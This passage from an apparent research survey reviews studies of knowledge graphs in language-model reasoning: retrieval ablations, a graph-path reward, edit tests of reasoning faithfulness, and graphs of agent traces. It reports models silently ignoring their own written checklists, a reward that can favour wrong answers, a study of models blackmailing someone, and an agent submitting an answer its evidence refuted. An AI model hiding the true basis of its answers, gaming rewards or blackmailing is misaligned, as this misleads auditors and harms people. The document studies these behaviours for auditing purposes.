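| GPT-5.2 with Agents-K1 | 46.7% | 36.7% | 35.0% | 39.4% |

Gemini-3's biology score rose from 5.0% to 28.8%, still lower than GPT-5.2's unaided score. GPT-5.2 gained only 2.2 points in biology, and most of its overall improvement came from physics. So the size of the gain depends heavily on what the model could already do.

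For this test, Cao and colleagues built a graph specifically for the benchmark by searching for papers relevant to each question and linking those papers, and the evidence in them, to the question. The models working alone received no papers. A model given the same papers as plain text might have improved just as much, but they didn't try that here.

The tests of Agents-K1 on three sets of general-knowledge questions that require several facts did include plain retrieval. On HotpotQA, the best model without retrieval scored 43.2%, plain retrieval of five passages scored 58.6%, and Agents-K1 scored 67.8%. Plain retrieval therefore accounted for over 60% of the improvement on HotpotQA, and for about 35% and 54% on the other two sets. The comparison is rough because the systems may have used different language models to write their answers.

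Huang and colleagues found similar results. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 76.2% of the college-level science problems in SciBench without retrieval, 88.6% with a commercial literature search, and 90.9% with the Large Knowledge Model. In chemistry, the figures were 64.8%, 72.8% and 74.1%. On a set of 500 biomedical questions, the two kinds of retrieval differed by one question. On each benchmark, the literature search gave at least 84% of the gain that the Large Knowledge Model gave.

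In a closer comparison, GPT-4o wrote cited answers from the same ten papers with and without graphs of the top three. Adding the graphs raised citation F1 by 5.3 points on one set of questions and 5.1 on another. Since the papers were the same, better search can't explain this gain. But the graphs also gave GPT-4o more text to work from, so it would help to know whether ordinary summaries of the same three papers would raise the score as much.

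Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026), in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, separate the graph from the search more cleanly. They tested three agents on 258 questions about a fictional bicycle factory:

- GRA could list, read and search the nodes of a knowledge graph and query the factory's data tables.
- RSA had the same instructions and the same tables, but searched ordinary documents instead of the graph.
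- SQA received all the documentation and table descriptions at once, about 17,000 tokens (pieces of text), and could then query the tables.

With the strongest model, DeepSeek V4-Pro with extended reasoning, GRA scored 88.4%, RSA 87.4% and SQA 83.3%, so most of GRA's lead over SQA remained without the graph. With the five other models for which GRA and RSA can be compared, the graph added 0.3 to 1.9 points, well within the margin of error. On this test, looking up only what a question needs helped more than the links between concepts did.

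Selective search requires a model that uses tools reliably. GPT-5 Nano, which made errors in 10% of its tool calls, scored 70.5% with the graph and 76.0% when it received everything at once.

The result may not carry over to scientific literature. The graph had only 235 nodes, and 147 of the 258 questions needed at most one link between data tables. Only 34 required a rule or definition from the written material. A graph has more opportunity to help when a question combines findings from several papers. Still, the study shows why the Agents-K1 results on research questions need a comparison with plain search, which could change how those results are interpreted.

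### A medical graph as a source of reward

The systems described so far use a graph when they answer, but some methods use one only during training. Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, use a graph to score a model's written reasoning, which avoids paying experts to mark each step.

Kansal and Jha take their graph from the Unified Medical Language System, a standard collection of medical terms and relations. A program follows a path through the graph, and a language model turns that path into a multiple-choice question about a patient. Each question therefore comes with a correct option and the path it was built from. They used 24,660 questions with paths of one to three hops for training and 3,675 others with paths of two to five hops for testing.

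They started from Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. It first learned to imitate worked solutions to 19,660 questions, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. They then used GRPO on the remaining 5,000, with this reward:

reward = correctness + path reward

coverage = path words found in the reasoning / all path words

path reward = min(1.2 × coverage + 0.3 × bonus, 1.5)

The correctness reward is 0.1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The bonus is 1 if the reasoning contains at least two path words and 0 otherwise. Another factor lowers the path reward for repetitive text.

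The concepts in the battery path from additive to electrode surface to capacity loss contain five words. Without repetition, the rewards are as follows.

| Path words in the reasoning | Answer | Coverage | Path reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Right | 1.0 | 1.50 | 1.60 |
| 3 | Right | 0.6 | 1.02 | 1.12 |
| 5 | Wrong | 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | Right | 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

A wrong answer that mentions the whole path can earn a higher reward than a right answer that mentions one word of it. That should be rare, since most right answers will contain more of the path. Small differences in wording probably matter more, because Kansal and Jha sampled only two outputs per question. Under the GRPO formula, the output with the higher reward gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however close their rewards are. If both answers are right, one extra path word determines which reasoning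 training reinforces.

### How much the path reward adds

The trained model answered 83.62% of the test questions correctly. The comparison model, which had supervised fine-tuning on all 24,660 questions but no reinforcement learning, got 75.95%. The 7.7-point gap therefore combines the effects of GRPO and the graph.

Kansal and Jha separated the two on a smaller model with 8 billion parameters.

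| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 70.86% |
| Then GRPO, rewarding correctness only | 79.54% |
| Then GRPO, rewarding path words only | 79.29% |
| Then GRPO, rewarding both | 82.20% |

Rewarding right answers accounts for 8.7 points of the improvement, and adding the path reward contributes another 2.7. More surprisingly, the path reward alone (third row) worked almost as well as rewarding right answers. Kansal and Jha take this as evidence that the graph is a sufficient guide to good reasoning. Another possible explanation is that the path often includes the concept named in the correct option, so rewarding path words also rewards mentioning the answer.

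Another result casts doubt on the 2.7-point gain. When Kansal and Jha combined the path reward with a simpler correctness score, 1 for right and 0 for wrong, accuracy was only 68.03%, lower than with no reinforcement learning. GRPO uses only the difference between the scores for a right and a wrong answer, which is 1 under the simpler score and 1.1 under the other. The two scores should therefore produce similar models, and without the path reward they did, with accuracies of 79.46% and 79.54%. With the path reward, the accuracies were 14 points apart, which suggests that training with it is unstable if nothing else changed between the runs. Repeated runs would show whether the 2.7-point gain is reliable.

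### Five hops and shared questions

The model did best on the longest paths. It answered 89.33% of the five-hop questions correctly, 11.1 points more than the fine-tuned comparison model. Neither had trained on paths longer than three hops. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both much larger general models, did worse on these questions. Kansal and Jha conclude that their model learned to combine facts into longer chains.

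However, a question built from five hops doesn't necessarily take five hops to answer. The same model did best on five-hop questions, which suggests that longer paths don't make questions harder. Kansal and Jha also graded the questions by difficulty, and the model scored only 56.75% on the hardest grade.

In one of their sample outputs, the model doesn't use the path. The question is about a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, who needs help with nutrition and muscle mass during chemotherapy. The correct option is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus, so she would need contraception. The published path runs through brain tumours and the drug hydroxycarbamide, but the model's reasoning includes neither. The model goes through the options one by one and picks the right one from general knowledge about steroids and pregnancy.

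A separate limit is that the training and test questions all come from one graph and were written in one way. Kansal and Jha checked for memorised paths and found little sign of them. Only 1% of test questions shared a chain of three triples with a training question, and accuracy on those was 78.4%, lower than the 82.0% on questions with no shared triples. But if the graph contains a false edge, the model can still learn it in training and be marked correct for it on the test. The model could also learn what kind of option the question writer tends to favour, which would give it an advantage over GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

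A fairer comparison is with QwQ-Med-3, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on similar questions. When each model's answer was chosen by majority vote over 16 attempts, Kansal and Jha's model was 2.5 points behind on the easiest grade of question, one or two points ahead on the middle three and 9.4 points ahead on the hardest. That is a good result for a model less than half the size. Questions that doctors wrote without the graph would be a better test of whether the result extends to medicine in general.

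The reward also doesn't measure whether an inference is valid, because the formula counts words from the concepts in the path but not the relations between them. "The additive damages the electrode surface and increases capacity loss" contains all five battery words, so it gets the same path reward as the correct statement. The method summary in the paper's appendix describes checking whole triples, which would be stricter, but the published formula doesn't check them.

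The reasoning about the 17-year-old makes an error of this kind when it describes her as "not yet of childbearing age", which is false and undermines its later case for contraception. The final answer is right, so nothing in this training would discourage the model from repeating the mistake.

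## Does the answer depend on the structure?

Kansal and Jha's model answered the question about anabolic steroids from general knowledge, and a reader could tell because its reasoning didn't mention the path. If the model had recited the path and still answered from general knowledge, it would have appeared to reason from the graph. Agreement between the structure and the answer can't rule this out, because the question influences both.

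Suppose a model writes a graph and an answer for each of 100 questions about battery additives, but always takes the answer directly from the question. The graph and answer can still agree on all 100. In 60 questions the additive sounds helpful, so the model writes "stabilises" in the graph and answers "slows capacity loss". In the other 40 it sounds harmful, so the model writes "damages" in the graph and answers "speeds up capacity loss".

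Now an experimenter writes "damages" into all 100 graphs and has the model answer again. The answers stay as they were, and only 40 match the graph. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust*, set out this difference in the notation of causal inference. The expression p(A | G) is how often answer A accompanies graph G when nobody interferes, and p(A | do(G)) is how often A follows when somebody forces the graph to be G. Here

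p(speeds up | damages) = 40/40 = 1

p(speeds up | do(damages)) = 40/100 = 0.4

If the answer depended fully on the graph, both numbers would be 1. Measurements without an intervention, such as the comparison of hidden states in Graph-PRefLexOR, can't distinguish these two kinds of model.

### Edits with one right answer

An edit is a useful test only if the correct new answer is unambiguous. Somov and colleagues used four tasks in which their fixed rule, C, determines that answer.

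| Task | Items | What the model writes first | Edit | Answer the edit implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem: grading chemistry answers | 1,233 | A checklist of 6 to 8 true-or-false items | Flip items | The new total |
| AVeriTeC: checking facts | 178 | Yes-or-no answers to 1 to 7 smaller questions | Flip answers | The opposite verdict |
| TabFact: checking claims against tables | 1,252 | A formal query | Change columns or operators | The opposite verdict |
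| CRUXEval: predicting what code returns | 788 | A trace of the variables, 3 to 15 steps long | Change one value | The recomputed output |

The experimenters tested twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Falcon and Gemma families. Each model wrote a structure and an answer. The experimenters then removed the answer and edited the structure, adding an error if it was correct and replacing it with the correct one if it was wrong. They placed the edited structure at the start of the model's own reply, kept the original question in the prompt, and let the model finish.

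Call the original structure and answer G and A, and the edited structure and new answer G\* and A\*. The two scores are

agreement score = share of items where A = C(G)

strict score = share of items where A = C(G) and A\* = C(G\*)

The gap between them is the share of items on which the model agreed with its own structure but not with the edited one.

In one chemistry question, students explain why removing each further electron from a silicon atom takes more energy, and why the fifth takes so much more than the fourth. For one student's answer, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model marked seven of eight checklist items true and gave a grade of 7. The experimenters then changed "correctly explains relationship of potential energy to ionization energy" from true to false. The grade is the number of true items, so it should have become 6, and the model did write 6. This example counts towards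 both scores. If the model had written 7 again, the example would have counted only towards agreement.

For another student, the model marked four checklist items true but gave a grade of 6. (Somov and colleagues describe this checklist as supporting a 6, which appears to be a miscount.) The correct checklist had two true items, and when given that checklist, the model gave a grade of 2. Although the model followed the correction, this case fails the strict score under the stated rule because the original grade didn't match the original checklist.

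### How often the answers followed

The table averages the published scores over all twelve models. The last column divides the gap by the agreement score.

| Task | Agreement | Strict | Gap | Share of agreeing answers lost after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 28% |
| Fact-checking | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 35% |
| Table claims | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 25% |
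| Code traces | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 51% |

Somov and colleagues put the three larger gaps at about 18 to 23 points, which matches their results if the largest model is left out. The small gap for table claims is less reassuring than it looks, because the models' answers matched their own queries only 29% of the time to begin with. Proportionally, agreement fell about as much as it did in chemistry.

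Larger models did better at chemistry grading, where the gap was 0.36 for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.06 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. On code, the gap grew with model size within the Qwen family, from 0.13 for the smallest model to 0.58 for the largest. The largest Qwen model agreed with its own traces 74% of the time, but its strict score was only 0.16. An auditor comparing its traces with its answers would have rated it the best of the twelve models.

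Models also followed harmful edits more readily than corrections, most clearly in chemistry grading and table claims. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fix a model's answer by correcting its checklist. But the comparison isn't quite fair, because the experimenters could correct a structure only where the model had got it wrong, and those items were probably harder.

### Miscalculation or bypass

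A model can fail to follow an edit for at least two reasons. It may misapply the rule to the edited structure, for instance by miscounting the true items. Or it may ignore the structure and answer from the question, as in the battery example. An auditor could correct the first kind of error with a calculator, but in the second case the structure doesn't explain the answer.

We can estimate how large a gap between the agreement and strict scores miscalculation alone would produce. Suppose a model always uses the structure but applies the rule correctly with probability p, independently each time. Its agreement score is then p and its strict score is p², so the gap is p × (1 − p). For chemistry grading, putting each model's agreement score into this formula gives an average gap of 0.19. The measured average was 0.18, so miscalculation could account for all of it, although real errors tend to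 recur on the same items, which would make the predicted gap smaller. For the largest Qwen model on code, the formula gives 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19, but the measured gap was 0.58, which miscalculation can't plausibly explain.

Bypass explains the code results better. The model still has the function and its input, so a model that is good at code can work out the original result without the trace. This would also explain why the gap grew with model size. The models could take a similar shortcut in fact-checking, since they reached the right verdict 82% of the time without a checklist and only about 60% with one.

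Somov and colleagues then gave eight of the models a tool that applied the rule for them. In chemistry grading, the model passed its list of true and false values to the tool, whose total became the grade. Most gaps fell below 0.03. The exceptions included two small models in chemistry grading, Gemma with 2 billion parameters (a gap of 0.26) and Falcon with 3 billion (0.18). Both had trouble even copying the checklist into the tool.

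They conclude that the gap is largely computational, but for code they interpret the same result as proof that the model bypassed the structure. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because with the tool the model no longer has to calculate or gets to write the answer itself. As with Prolog, the answer then depends on the structure by design. A better test would sort the failures that occur without a tool, which the scores currently count together. If a model repeats its original answer after the edit, it probably bypassed the structure, and if it gives some third answer, it probably miscalculated.

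The tool also lowered average accuracy from 49% to 28% on table claims, from 40% to 30% on code and from 59% to 50% on fact-checking, while accuracy in chemistry barely changed. When the tool computes the answer, any error in the structure carries over into the answer, whereas a model that bypasses a bad structure can still be right. So making the answer depend on the structure is worthwhile only if the structure is good or somebody is going to check it. A model can also satisfy such a design by putting a finished answer into the code, as in Mellgren and colleagues' Prolog wrappers.

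### Is the model right to ignore the edit?

A harmful edit makes the structure contradict the question. In the silicon example, the student did explain potential energy correctly, and a careful teacher who found that item marked false might well restore the point. The standard prompt did not mention that the checklist might be changed, and the edited version appeared as part of the models' own reply. Perhaps a model that ignores the edit is only correcting what looks like its own mistake.

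That doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because models followed harmful edits more readily than corrections, even though corrections agree with the question. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that misread a student's answer may misread it again when it sees the corrected checklist, and the correction would then seem to contradict the question too.

Changing the instructions is a more direct test. One version of the prompt said that the structure might have been altered and that the structure took priority over the question. A stronger version called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". Somov and colleagues report limited and inconsistent effects. On average, the strongest prompt raised the strict score over the standard prompt by about three points in chemistry grading and six in fact-checking. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score rose from 0.52 to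 0.63 in chemistry grading but fell from 0.31 to 0.21 in fact-checking.

Some larger models, however, responded much more in fact-checking. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen went from 0.50 to 0.76 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 0.59 to 0.75. For these models, much of the gap seems to have come from uncertainty about which source to trust, as the objection suggests. The largest Qwen model fell to 0.01, apparently because of a formatting failure, since its accuracy also fell to zero on a task with only two possible verdicts. On code, the largest Qwen's strict score stayed at about 0.15 with every prompt. It kept returning answers that didn't match the trace, even when told it would be judged only on following it.

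The objection is therefore a partial defence of the models' behaviour, but it doesn't help the auditor. If a model overrides its checklist without saying so, the checklist it shows isn't the basis of the grade, even if the grade is sensible. A model that wrote "item 7 should be true, so I have restored the point" would be sensible and easy to audit.

### Training a model to follow edits

Somov and colleagues also trained two 8-billion-parameter models to follow edits, using direct preference optimization (DPO). Like the ORPO stage of Graph-PRefLexOR's training, DPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. In this study, the preferred answer followed the edit and the rejected one followed the original. The table gives the strict scores.

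| Task | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Fact-checking | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Table claims | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| Code traces | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Only one of the eight changes is large. Llama's gain on code is also uncertain, because results varied widely between three training runs.

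The fact-checking result for Qwen is the most instructive. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its agreement score from 0.72 to 0.93, but it followed edits no better than before, so the gap grew from 0.41 to 0.64. The model had improved greatly on the measures developers usually report, and its checklists would have looked more convincing. This result supports the recommendation in *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) that researchers who treat written reasoning as evidence should test whether it represents the model's decision process.

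### Models that reason at length

These experiments leave out the models that people now use for difficult scientific work. Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning to keep the comparison fair, and they tested no closed frontier model because their method requires control over the model's reply. A model that reasons before answering might count checklist items more reliably, and it would also have more room to work out the answer from the question.

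Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, ran a related test on twelve open reasoning models with reasoning switched on, but they edited prose rather than a formal structure. For each of 7,186 questions, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer, and the researchers placed it at the start of the tested model's reasoning. They kept only the cases where the planted argument contradicted the tested model's own conclusion.

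For an output to pass, the model had to explain any change in its position, with or without the planted argument. The planted argument also had to change the position taken in either the later reasoning or the answer. Overall, 49.7% of outputs failed. The pass rate was 24% for code and 28% for mathematics, compared with 52% for questions about biomedical abstracts and 58% for claims about tables from scientific papers.

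Most failures were unexplained changes of position after the planted argument. In a typical "silent correction", the reasoning follows the flawed argument but the answer is still right. An auditor would consider these real failures. But the scoring is too harsh on a model that points out the planted flaw and returns to its original answer. Readers would want this response, but it fails the second condition because neither the model's position nor its answer has changed. The 49.7% therefore probably overstates the problem somewhat.

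Model size again didn't reliably predict the pass rate, which rose from 42% to 73% between the 8- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models but fell from 32% to 27.5% between the 20- and 120-billion-parameter versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Training seemed to matter more. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning lowered the pass rate from 60% to 46% in one model family and from 61% to 51% in another. Han and colleagues suggest that rewards for format and correct answers don't encourage coherent reasoning. Graph-PRefLexOR's reward includes both and could have the same effect, but nobody has run this test on it.

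Han and colleagues also explain why closed models are hard to test. Providers often attach signatures to the models' reasoning to detect changes. When the experimenters instead put altered reasoning in the conversation, the models often treated it as something the user had written.

### Can an edit understate dependence?

A model might ignore an edit because the new text is out of place, not because it ignores its reasoning in general. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in scenarios where a model might blackmail someone. The researchers inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the model's reasoning. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts had little effect on the rate of blackmail. The researchers then had the model continue from the same point many times and picked continuations that expressed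 the same idea. These had much larger effects, and for some ideas they eliminated the blackmail.

Handwritten edits to prose can therefore make reasoning look less important than it is. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tries to avoid this by keeping only edits that barely change the text's length and don't make it much less probable under the model.

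The problem is less serious for checklists. A language model has no separate record of who wrote the text in front of it. If the model had marked item 7 false itself and everything else the same, the text would be identical to the edited checklist, and the probabilities of each grade would be the same. Resampling helps when an idea can be worded in many ways, but a flipped "true" can only become "false". Edges in a knowledge graph fall in between, because "damages", "corrodes" and "destabilises" could all replace "stabilises", so a careful experimenter would try several.

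### Battery problems with a graph supplied

A graph that the user supplies is simpler to edit because it is part of the prompt, so this works with closed models too. In *The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis*, Sourav, Baibakova and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral-7B to propose solutions to 100 problems in battery science. All three models are well behind the current frontier.

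Each problem came with a graph of 15 to 18 triples covering the material, what goes wrong with it, a proposed intervention, the mechanism, the property to improve and the claimed outcome. The graph therefore contained most of a solution already, and much of the experiment concerns whether the models repeated it. The experimenters kept the problem fixed and changed the graph:

- **Real:** some or all of the problem's own triples.
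- **Random:** triples from a different problem.
- **Shuffled:** the right concepts with their relation labels mixed up.
- **Reduced:** only the 1, 2, 4 or 8 triples that a formula ranked as most relevant, or the same number chosen in other ways.
- **None:** the problem alone.

They scored the hypotheses with three automatic measures. Recall is the share of the graph's objects (the last part of each triple) that appear in the hypothesis. Coverage is the share of the individual words in those objects that appear in it. The relation score checks whether the hypothesis contains a keyword for each kind of relation in the graph, such as "through" for a mechanism or "improve" for an outcome.

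Our two-triple battery graph has the objects "electrode surface" and "capacity loss", and we treat its two relations as a mechanism and an outcome. The hypothesis "the additive will improve cycle life through a more stable electrode surface" contains one of the two objects, so recall is 0.5, and two of their four words, so coverage is also 0.5. It has a keyword for each relation, so the relation score is 1. But the opposite hypothesis, "the additive will reduce cycle life through damage to the electrode surface", gets the same three scores, because "reduce" is also an outcome keyword. The measures detect borrowed wording, but they don't measure whether a hypothesis preserves the graph's meaning.

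| Difference | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, real graph minus random graph | +0.29 | +0.04 | +0.01 |
| Relation score, real minus shuffled | +0.19 | +0.01 | −0.08 |
| Coverage, real graph minus no graph | +0.76 | +0.06 | +0.01 |

Gemini's answers depended strongly on the graph. It used more of a relevant graph than of an irrelevant one, and shuffling the relations changed its wording. Llama's answers depended on the graph slightly, and Mistral's hardly at all. Sourav and colleagues write that shuffled graphs degraded Mistral's performance, but the minus sign in the result means that Mistral scored higher with those graphs.

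The last row exaggerates the effect of the graph. Without a graph, there is nothing to compare the hypothesis with, so the experimenters set coverage to zero by convention. When they compared every hypothesis with the problem's full graph, those written without a graph also contained a substantial part of the full graph's content. The models had either learned this content in training or inferred it from the problem.

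Mistral's result is also less clear than the table suggests. In a smaller check with repeated sampling, its recall was 0.82 with the real graph and 0.83 with a random one, which is hard to reconcile with its near-zero coverage in the main experiment. Llama's recall was 0.86 and 0.88. These figures suggest that both models copy whatever graph they receive, even one about a different battery problem. Mistral showed no preference for relevant facts in either case, but a model that ignores its graph needs very different safeguards from one that copies any graph.

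### Half the graph is often enough

The compressive hypothesis in the title is that a small part of the graph can have most of the effect of the whole graph. To test it, Sourav and colleagues used embeddings to measure how much each hypothesis differed in meaning from the one written with the full graph, with zero indicating the same meaning. The average distance was 0.37 with one selected triple, 0.32 with four and 0.04 with eight.

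The eight triples described as "compact" are about half of a typical graph. With a quarter of the graph, the hypothesis was almost as far from the full-graph version as it was with a single triple.

The choice of triples mattered surprisingly little. The experimenters compared their relevance formula with random selection on 30 problems. The table shows how much of the full graph's content appeared in the hypothesis.

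| Triples supplied | Llama, selected | Llama, random | Mistral, selected | Mistral, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

Random triples did slightly better every time. This may be because the formula favours triples whose objects share words with the problem statement, which the model already has. Random triples are more likely to add new information.

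Half of the triples led to about 80% of the content. The graph may repeat objects in several triples, or the models may have filled in the rest themselves. Sourav and colleagues conclude that their graphs are redundant, with several routes to much the same hypothesis.

The claimed outcomes in the graph may have revealed the answer. Removing them lowered Gemini's relation score from 0.58 to 0.44, so they clearly mattered. Using only half of the remaining triples, eight in all, did as well as using all of them, with a score of 0.46. However, this control left in the proposed interventions and mechanisms, which are the core of a solution.

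To test whether graphs improve the science, one materials-science postdoc rated hypotheses for five problems without knowing which had used a graph. On a five-point scale, average scores for specific mechanisms were 2.4 without a graph, 3.8 with eight triples and 4.0 with the full graph. Scientific plausibility barely changed, scoring 3.8, 3.8 and 4.0. Faithfulness to the supplied evidence rose most, from 2.0 to 4.2, but the models without a graph had never seen that evidence. The experimenters had also chosen the five problems because the full-graph hypotheses repeated every object in the graph. One rater and five favourable cases are not enough to show that graphs lead to better hypotheses in general, and Sourav and colleagues treat the ratings only as a qualitative check.

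### Naming the fact behind a hypothesis

Deleting a fact from the graph and checking whether the hypothesis changes can fail to show an auditor which facts the hypothesis came from, because some facts are redundant. Suppose a battery graph contains both "additive, stabilises, electrode surface" and "additive, prevents, surface cracking", and either would lead the model to propose the additive. Deleting one leaves the other, so each fact looks irrelevant, although the model needed at least one of them. If the model already learned about the additive in training, even deleting both changes nothing.

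Testing facts in groups would reveal such overlaps, but the number of groups grows quickly with the size of the graph. A graph with 16 triples has 120 pairs and 65,536 subsets. Each test also needs several samples, because a model can word the same hypothesis differently between runs.

Replacing a fact with a contradictory one is often more informative than deleting it, because the model can't just fill the gap from memory. Sourav and colleagues also tried this and found that falsifying highly relevant facts changed the hypotheses more than falsifying marginal ones. So the models did respond to central facts, even though a random half of the graph could often replace the whole.

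The auditor's task is easier when a question has one correct answer and one path leads to it. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 general-knowledge questions with graphs from Wikidata. He scored answers from 0 to 1 by their overlap with the correct ones. With four of the models, he kept the triples on the path to the answer and replaced all the others with unrelated triples. The score barely changed, from 0.579 to 0.583. With all six models, he replaced the entire graph with one from another question. The score fell from 0.579 to 0.005 when the prompt told the models to use only the supplied facts.

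When the prompt also allowed the models to use their own knowledge, the wrong graph lowered the score from 0.627 to 0.231. Nearly all of the remaining score came from memory, since the models scored 0.551 with the wrong graph on questions they could already answer without one, and 0.006 on the others. So the answer clearly depended on the path when the model had no other source, and much less when it did. A scientific auditor can make the same comparison by also asking the question without a graph, and can't credit a fact in the graph for anything that appears in that answer.

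Canedo reported that the models gave no sign when a graph was the wrong one. Ren and colleagues similarly found that systems that retrieve graphs are often highly confident even when the graph is incomplete or unreliable. A model's confidence is therefore a poor substitute for these tests.

One of Sourav and colleagues' examples concerns a polymer-gel electrolyte for batteries. Without a graph, the model proposed "tailored amphiphilic additives" that would disrupt a dense layer of charge and make it easier for lithium ions to shed their surrounding solvent. With the full graph, it proposed a low-molecular-weight fluorinated ether additive that would work in much the same way. An auditor can't attribute the mechanism to the graph, because the model also proposed it without one. The fluorinated ether is a good candidate for a detail that came from a particular triple, and an auditor could test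 this by replacing that triple with one about a different additive.

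## What graphs drawn from a model's reasoning show

An experimenter can test a model by replacing a triple in a graph only if the graph is in the model's context when it answers. Researchers also draw graphs afterwards, either from the reasoning the model wrote or from the numbers inside the network, and these graphs are evidence of different things.

| Graph | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|
| Written by the model before its answer, as in Graph-PRefLexOR | What the model wrote down. The answer may depend on it, and edits can test whether it does. |
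| Drawn by an analyst from finished reasoning | How the written steps fit together for a reader. The answer can't depend on this graph, though it may depend on the text. |
| Drawn between features inside the network | How parts of the computation affect each other, provided that changing one part inside the network changes the others. |

Suppose a model writes that an additive stabilises the electrode surface, and then that capacity loss will slow. If an analyst draws an arrow from the first statement to the second, the arrow shows only that a reader would take the first as a reason for the second.

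### How AI scientists handle evidence

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) draws graphs of this kind for AI agents, which are language models that repeatedly call tools and read the results. The agents' tasks came from eight areas, such as running materials simulations and identifying an unknown molecule from its spectra. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-OSS-120B, all now well behind the best current models. The study covers more than 25,000 runs, and the graphs come from 626 traces, or full records of a run.

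Claude Sonnet 4.5 drew the graphs in two passes. In the first, it labelled steps in the trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments (interpretations of a result) or commitments (settling on an answer without enough support). In the second, it added arrows, for example from a hypothesis to the test that addresses it or to an updated version of the hypothesis. It had to support every label and arrow with a quotation from the trace. A program then searched the graphs for patterns.

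| Pattern | How it appears in the graph | Share of traces |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs never updated | No arrow from a hypothesis to a revised one | 71% |
| Ignored evidence | A piece of evidence that informs nothing later | 68% |
| Untested claim | A hypothesis with no arrow to a test | 53% |
| Revision after contrary evidence | Evidence against a hypothesis leads to a new one | 26% |
| Convergent evidence | Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 7% |

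Some failures are clear from the text. In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed that a molecule was an isopropyl ester and simulated its spectrum. The simulation had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from three, and the agent wrote, "So this isn't isopropyl ester." It then submitted the isopropyl ester as its final answer, on the grounds that simulations can have errors.

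The rates are harder to interpret. A trace counts towards the 68% if the agent ignored even one piece of evidence. An agent that randomly overlooked 5% of its results would miss at least one in 68% of traces with 22 results. This may be why Claude, which performed best and made the most tool calls, ignored evidence in 81% of its traces, compared with 35% for GPT-OSS.

The rules for drawing arrows also inflate the figure. An arrow can run from evidence to a hypothesis, a judgment or a commitment, but not to a test. If an agent retrieves a crystal structure and passes it straight to a simulation, the graph can't record that it used the evidence. Every tool output also counts as evidence, even a message confirming that a file was saved. Both problems should be worst in routine workflows, where the rate was highest, at 82%, compared with 60% in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses.

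The 63% figure for untested claims in those hypothesis-driven tasks is more convincing because the rules do allow an arrow from a hypothesis to a test. However, Claude's instructions were to leave out any arrow it was unsure of, and the program counts a missing arrow as a failure. For revision after contrary evidence, the detailed results list 41% for Claude and 21% for GPT-4o, but the text of the same appendix gives 4% and 1%.

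Three experts checked Claude's labelling of 25 traces. They agreed with Claude on 95.7% of items and with each other on 92.6%. The reported counts suggest that they marked each existing label and arrow as correct or incorrect. This tests whether the arrows in the graph are correct but not whether Claude missed any, and missing arrows matter more for these patterns.

The experts' agreement with each other is also less impressive after a correction for chance. Cohen's kappa makes that correction:

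kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each mark a random 95% of items as correct, they will agree about 90% of the time. The experts' kappa was only 0.067, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Ríos-García and colleagues prefer an adjusted kappa, which assumes 50% agreement by chance and comes to 0.853. The adjusted figure is reasonable evidence that disagreements were rare, but the experts hardly agreed on which labels were wrong.

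The written traces seem to influence what the agents do. When the experimenters replayed a failed run up to its last step or two and let the agent continue, it succeeded at most 12% of the time in the spectroscopy and ion-identification tasks.

### The right verdict for different reasons

A model can reason well without reasoning as a human expert did. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, compared the two on 84 false health claims, each of which cites a real study that doesn't support it. A model received the claim and the study and gave a verdict with an explanation. When the verdict was "incorrect", GPT-5 turned the explanation into a graph and did the same for a review by expert fact-checkers. Both graphs had to follow one pattern:

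claim → study context → findings → premise → fallacy

The premise is the reason the study doesn't support the claim, and the fallacy is the type of error. For a claim about the drug hydroxychloroquine, the fact-checkers' graph has one path, which ends in "hasty generalization". The model's graph has a matching path and a second one ending in "fallacy of exclusion", or leaving out relevant evidence.

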